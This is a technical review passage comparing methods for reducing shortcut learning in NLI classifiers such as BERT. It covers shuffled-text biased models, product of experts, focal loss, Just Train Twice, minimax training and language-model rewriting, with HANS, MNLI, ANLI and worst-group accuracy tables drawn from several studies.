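Choosing the block length on HANS training examples makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Averaged over the four block lengths in the table, the gains are about 2.5 points for product of experts and 3.5 for focal loss, compared with 3.1 and 4.8 at the chosen length. So the selection probably added about a point, and most of the gain doesn't depend on it.

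A more serious gap is that the paper reports only overall HANS accuracy. If BERT gets 98% of the entailed pairs right, as it typically does, then it gets about 29% of the non-entailed pairs right with ordinary training and about 39% with debiased focal loss. But if focal loss lowered accuracy on entailed pairs to 80%, BERT would have to get about 57% of the non-entailed pairs right to reach the same overall score. BERT is unreliable in both cases, but its errors are different. The overall scores also can't be compared with those of Forced Invalidation, which were reported separately for each heuristic. Puli and colleagues don't report how the two methods affect accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs either.

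### Accuracy on rare combinations of label and negation

For Just Train Twice, Puli and colleagues repeated an experiment from the method's original paper. The experiment pools MNLI's training and development data and splits them again, with 206,175 pairs for training and 123,712 for testing. The test pairs fall into six groups, according to their label and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The main score is accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate.

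| Training | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| Just Train Twice, original version | 71.3% | 79.1% |
| With premise masked | 72.1% | 79.9% |
| With blocks of 1 word (selected) | 74.3% | 79.7% |
| With blocks of 2 words | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| With blocks of 3 words | 72.0% | 80.1% |
| With blocks of 4 words | 73.4% | 80.4% |

Shuffled text did better than the original version on both measures at every block length, but the differences are small and the paper gives no spread for the scores. The original Just Train Twice paper reported 72.6% for the worst group, while Puli and colleagues got 71.3% with the same settings and attribute the difference to random seeds. This 1.3-point difference is larger than the gain from blocks of two or three words.

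The ranking of the block lengths also looks partly random. Blocks of four came second, but the scores should fall steadily as the blocks get longer, because shorter blocks remove more of the meaning while negation words remain after shuffling at any length.

Compared with ordinary training, the selected version gains 6.4 points in the worst group and loses 2.7 points on average. The average loss is about 3,300 more errors on the test set. If the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation, which make up about 1% of the data, the gain corrects only about 80 errors. This trade makes sense for someone who expects negation to be a misleading cue where the model will be used, but little sense if the new data resemble MNLI.

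### ANLI and pairs edited by people

HANS and the negation groups test for shortcuts that were already known. Puli and colleagues also tested the three-word versions on ANLI, where ordinary training scored 23.1%, 28.2% and 29.8% in the three rounds. Product of experts added 1.7, 1.0 and 0.6 points, and focal loss added 1.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The first-round gains are statistically significant for both methods, as is the second-round gain for product of experts.

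These results are still weak evidence of robustness because all the scores are below chance, and almost any change in a below-chance model's answers tends to raise its score.

The other, more revealing test uses pairs in which people had edited either the premise or the hypothesis to change the label. A classifier trained on MNLI in the ordinary way scored 68.8% on them.

| Input to the biased model | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
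|---|---|---|
| Known shortcuts | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Shuffled, blocks of 3 words | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Premise masked | 68.6% | 69.3% |

None of these methods clearly beats ordinary training, and focal loss with shuffled text is 3.3 points worse. Puli and colleagues conclude that their models do about as well as, or better than, a BERT fine-tuned on edited pairs, which scored 66.2%. But that BERT had only about 7,000 training pairs, compared with nearly 400,000 in MNLI, so ordinary training on MNLI is the fairer baseline.

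The shuffled text probably caused the fall, rather than focal loss itself, since focal loss did well with the other two biased models. The biased model may have learned valid relations between words, such as that dogs are animals, and focal loss may then have reduced the weight of training pairs that would help the classifier learn them. Small edits often change the label by replacing a word or two, so a classifier that makes less use of word meanings would do worse on them. Product of experts lost only 0.4 points, perhaps because it reduces the influence of those training pairs less sharply.

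Puli and colleagues showed more directly for images that removing meaning helps. On their bird photos, training with a biased model that saw intact images scored below 70%, close to the 68% of ordinary training, while training with one that saw small shuffled patches scored nearly 87%. They report no such control for NLI. Using product of experts with a biased model trained on intact sentences would show whether shuffling matters or whether any imperfect second model would be enough.

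### Other methods that don't name the shortcuts

Several rival methods use this kind of imperfect second model. In *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, Korakakis and Vlachos (2023) compare some of them with their own method. All the scores are for BERT-base trained on MNLI, and those in the middle four rows come from the papers that introduced the methods.

| Method | MNLI | HANS |
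|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4% | 62.6% |
| Product of experts, known shortcuts | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Product of experts, very small BERT as biased model | 83.2% | 67.9% |
| Biased model trained on a small part of the data | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Extra fine-tuning on examples that a model forgets or never learns | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Minimax training | 83.6% | 72.8% |

Minimax training has two models with opposite goals. For each batch of examples, a small auxiliary network gives every pair a weight. The main model then changes to reduce the weighted loss, and the auxiliary changes to increase it:

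min_θ max_φ Σ g_φ(x, y) · ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

Here f is the main model, g is the auxiliary model and ℓ is the ordinary loss. The auxiliary raises the loss by giving more weight to pairs that the main model gets wrong, and the shortcuts often fail on these pairs. A constant is added to every weight so that easy pairs still count in training. Without the constant, accuracy on HANS was about the same, but accuracy on ordinary pairs fell more.

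The auxiliary takes only an average of word vectors as input, so shuffling the words would not change the weights it gives. Unlike a biased model trained on shuffled text, it also receives the gold label and follows the main model's errors as they change. Still, the best score in the table came from a method whose second model ignores word order, which suggests that keeping phrases intact within blocks is not essential.

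Shuffled text does no better than the alternatives here, but a direct replication casts doubt on some of these results. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained BERT-base in several ways on the same MNLI data, with three seeds for each. The accuracy on entailed pairs is calculated from the other two HANS columns.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, all pairs | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
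| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.0% | 98% | 20.0% |
| Product of experts, known shortcuts | 83.3% | 69.8% | 81% | 58.5% |
| Product of experts, weak biased model | 82.5% | 59.8% | 90% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.7% | 58.3% | 83% | 33.8% |
| Sentences rewritten by a language model | 84.5% | 64.7% | 98% | 31.7% |

The two methods that find hard examples automatically gained 9 and 14 points on the non-entailed pairs but lost about as much on the entailed ones. They mostly made BERT less likely to answer "entailment", without making it much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Methods that used known shortcuts gained far more than they lost. Splitting Puli and colleagues' scores the same way would show which pattern the results from shuffled text follow.

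Ordinary BERT scored 59.0%, 62.6% and 63.6% in these three studies, a range about as large as the gain from shuffling. Alavi's 69.8% for known shortcuts is an improvement of nearly 11 points, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' 69.3% is less than six points above Puli and colleagues' baseline. Ranking shuffled text against the alternatives would require a comparison within one study, and nobody seems to have published one.

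Choosing a stronger model can help more than any of these methods. In Korakakis and Vlachos's experiments, RoBERTa-large scored 74.9% on HANS with ordinary training, above every BERT-base model in their comparison. Minimax training raised the score to 79.1%.

Deleting the pairs that support a shortcut avoids training a second model, but it can leave a classifier with low accuracy. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) removed two kinds of pairs from MNLI: high-overlap entailments, and contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis. Ordinary training on the remaining data scored only 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS. One likely reason is that the deletion creates the reverse shortcut, since high overlap now occurs mostly in pairs that are not entailments. The paper's own method, *InterpoLL*, scored 65.3% and 71.9% after the same deletion.

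### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A model can score higher on HANS without becoming more robust in general. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used product of experts to discourage BERT from relying on word overlap. HANS accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, but accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.1% on pairs selected because their surface patterns suggest the wrong label. The average over four general test sets also fell, from 58.0 to 56.6. Accuracy on pairs that test word relations such as antonyms rose by about two points.

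Targeting several shortcuts together was even harder. When Liu and colleagues multiplied in three biased models, for overlap, hypothesis cues and sentence length, HANS accuracy was 61.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Combining the predictions of three separately trained models reached 72.5%. Multiplying separate models may count the same evidence more than once. A shuffled pair also contains all three kinds of cue, but a single biased model can learn them jointly.

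In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested more directly what a model learns in place of a shortcut. They built datasets with two planted shortcuts and gave the biased model only the first. The table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with each shortcut, where 50% means no reliance, and its accuracy on pairs that contained neither shortcut.

| Task | Targeted shortcut, ordinary → product of experts | Hidden shortcut, ordinary → product of experts | Accuracy without shortcuts, ordinary → product of experts |
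|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 50% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 70% |
| "And" and "or" | 85% → 50% | 64% → 75% | 100% → 94% |
| Common-sense pronouns | 92% → 48% | 73% → 100% | 50% → 51% |

In every case, product of experts removed the targeted shortcut, but BERT relied more on the hidden one. Testing only for the targeted shortcut would have made the method look successful. The planted shortcuts were much cleaner than those in real data, but DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, behaved similarly.

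Ravichander and colleagues also removed the hidden shortcut from the data. On the pronoun task, BERT stayed near 50% whichever method they used. Discouraging a shortcut won't help if the model can't learn the task from the available examples. Giving less weight to biased examples did raise accuracy from 87% to 96% on an easier task, comparing the first numbers of two sequences.

Shuffled text might avoid some of this shifting because it captures many shortcuts at once. In the synonym task, both planted shortcuts consist of particular words, so they would survive the shuffle, but so would the evidence for the right answer. In one pair, the thing a group hates most is "the sickness" in the premise and "the illness" in the hypothesis, and a model can recognize these synonyms in any order. The biased model could therefore learn the task itself, and product of experts would then discourage the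 main model from learning it. Shuffling also destroys shortcuts that depend on a word's position, so the main model could still use them.

Alavi offers an explanation of why removing one shortcut can cause new errors. In a simplified linear model, each feature adds its strength if it supports the correct label and subtracts it if it doesn't, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Take the premise "The doctor called the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The doctor did not call the lawyer." Suppose that meaning has a strength of 1, and that overlap and negation each have a strength of 2:

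- With both shortcuts, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the answer is right.
- Without the negation shortcut, it is 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is wrong.
- Without either shortcut, it is 1, so the answer is right again.

The negation shortcut had been compensating for the overlap shortcut. In this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group, but it can lower accuracy in other groups at intermediate steps. Similarly, BERT's HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.6% when an automated search added only rewrites with wordier hypotheses to the training data. It reached 62.3% after the search had added up to six kinds of rewrite.

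### Rewriting sentences with language models

The main alternative in recent work is to change the shortcuts and keep the meaning, the reverse of what shuffling does. Alavi had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite MNLI pairs under 12 instructions, such as adding a negation, reducing word overlap or changing names, without changing the label. A separate NLI model then filtered out rewrites that no longer seemed to fit the label. Training BERT on the remaining rewrites raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7% and left MNLI accuracy almost unchanged.

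That gain is slightly larger than the 4.8 points from shuffled text, but the baselines differ. The rewrites did not reduce accuracy on the entailed pairs, a clear advantage over the biased models in the same study. However, they rarely contained what HANS tests, since at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs with complete overlap. They also took about 4.5 hours to generate on a high-end graphics processor, while shuffling takes almost no time. Product of experts does need a second model, and in this study it took about 1.7 times as long to train as ordinary BERT.

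Language models can also miss shortcuts that shuffled text preserves automatically. Alavi prompted Qwen to compare pairs that were easy for BERT with pairs that were hard and to propose what distinguished them. Qwen never proposed word overlap, and most of the differences that the checks confirmed were stylistic. In *UNMASK*, by contrast, the language model identified both overlap and negation, and the resulting training improved HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points.

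Román Jaimes, whose rewrites change the label, found that the rest of the training data matters. After fine-tuning only on the selected pairs and their rewrites, ELECTRA-Small did equally well on the edited test pairs, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary pairs in each pass limited the loss to one point. The same process produced the training and test edits, a weakness similar to that of choosing the block length on HANS examples, and the study did not test on HANS.

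No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have built a biased model from shuffled n-grams. Wang and Wei used the same kind of shuffling in 2026, but to study what models extract from written reasoning. Researchers still build biased models from other reduced inputs. *DBR* (2025) uses only the words in each example that most strongly suggest a label, and trains a one-layer network on up to 3,000 examples. Such a small model has less chance to learn what words mean than a full BERT given every word of a shuffled pair.

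*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a biased model that takes only the hypothesis as input. The paper's main model scored 89.1% on SNLI and agreed with the biased model on 45.0% of pairs. The biased model was right 45.8% of the time, and a perfect classifier would agree with it exactly that often, so agreement should not go much lower. But ELECTRA-Small reached 61.6% accuracy from SNLI hypotheses alone, so this biased model must have missed many of the cues in them.

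It is also unclear how much these methods matter for models used without fine-tuning on MNLI. In Alavi's study, Qwen2.5-7B answered from instructions alone and got 88.9% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, far more than any of the fine-tuned models. Its accuracy on MNLI was 73.8%, about 11 points below BERT's.
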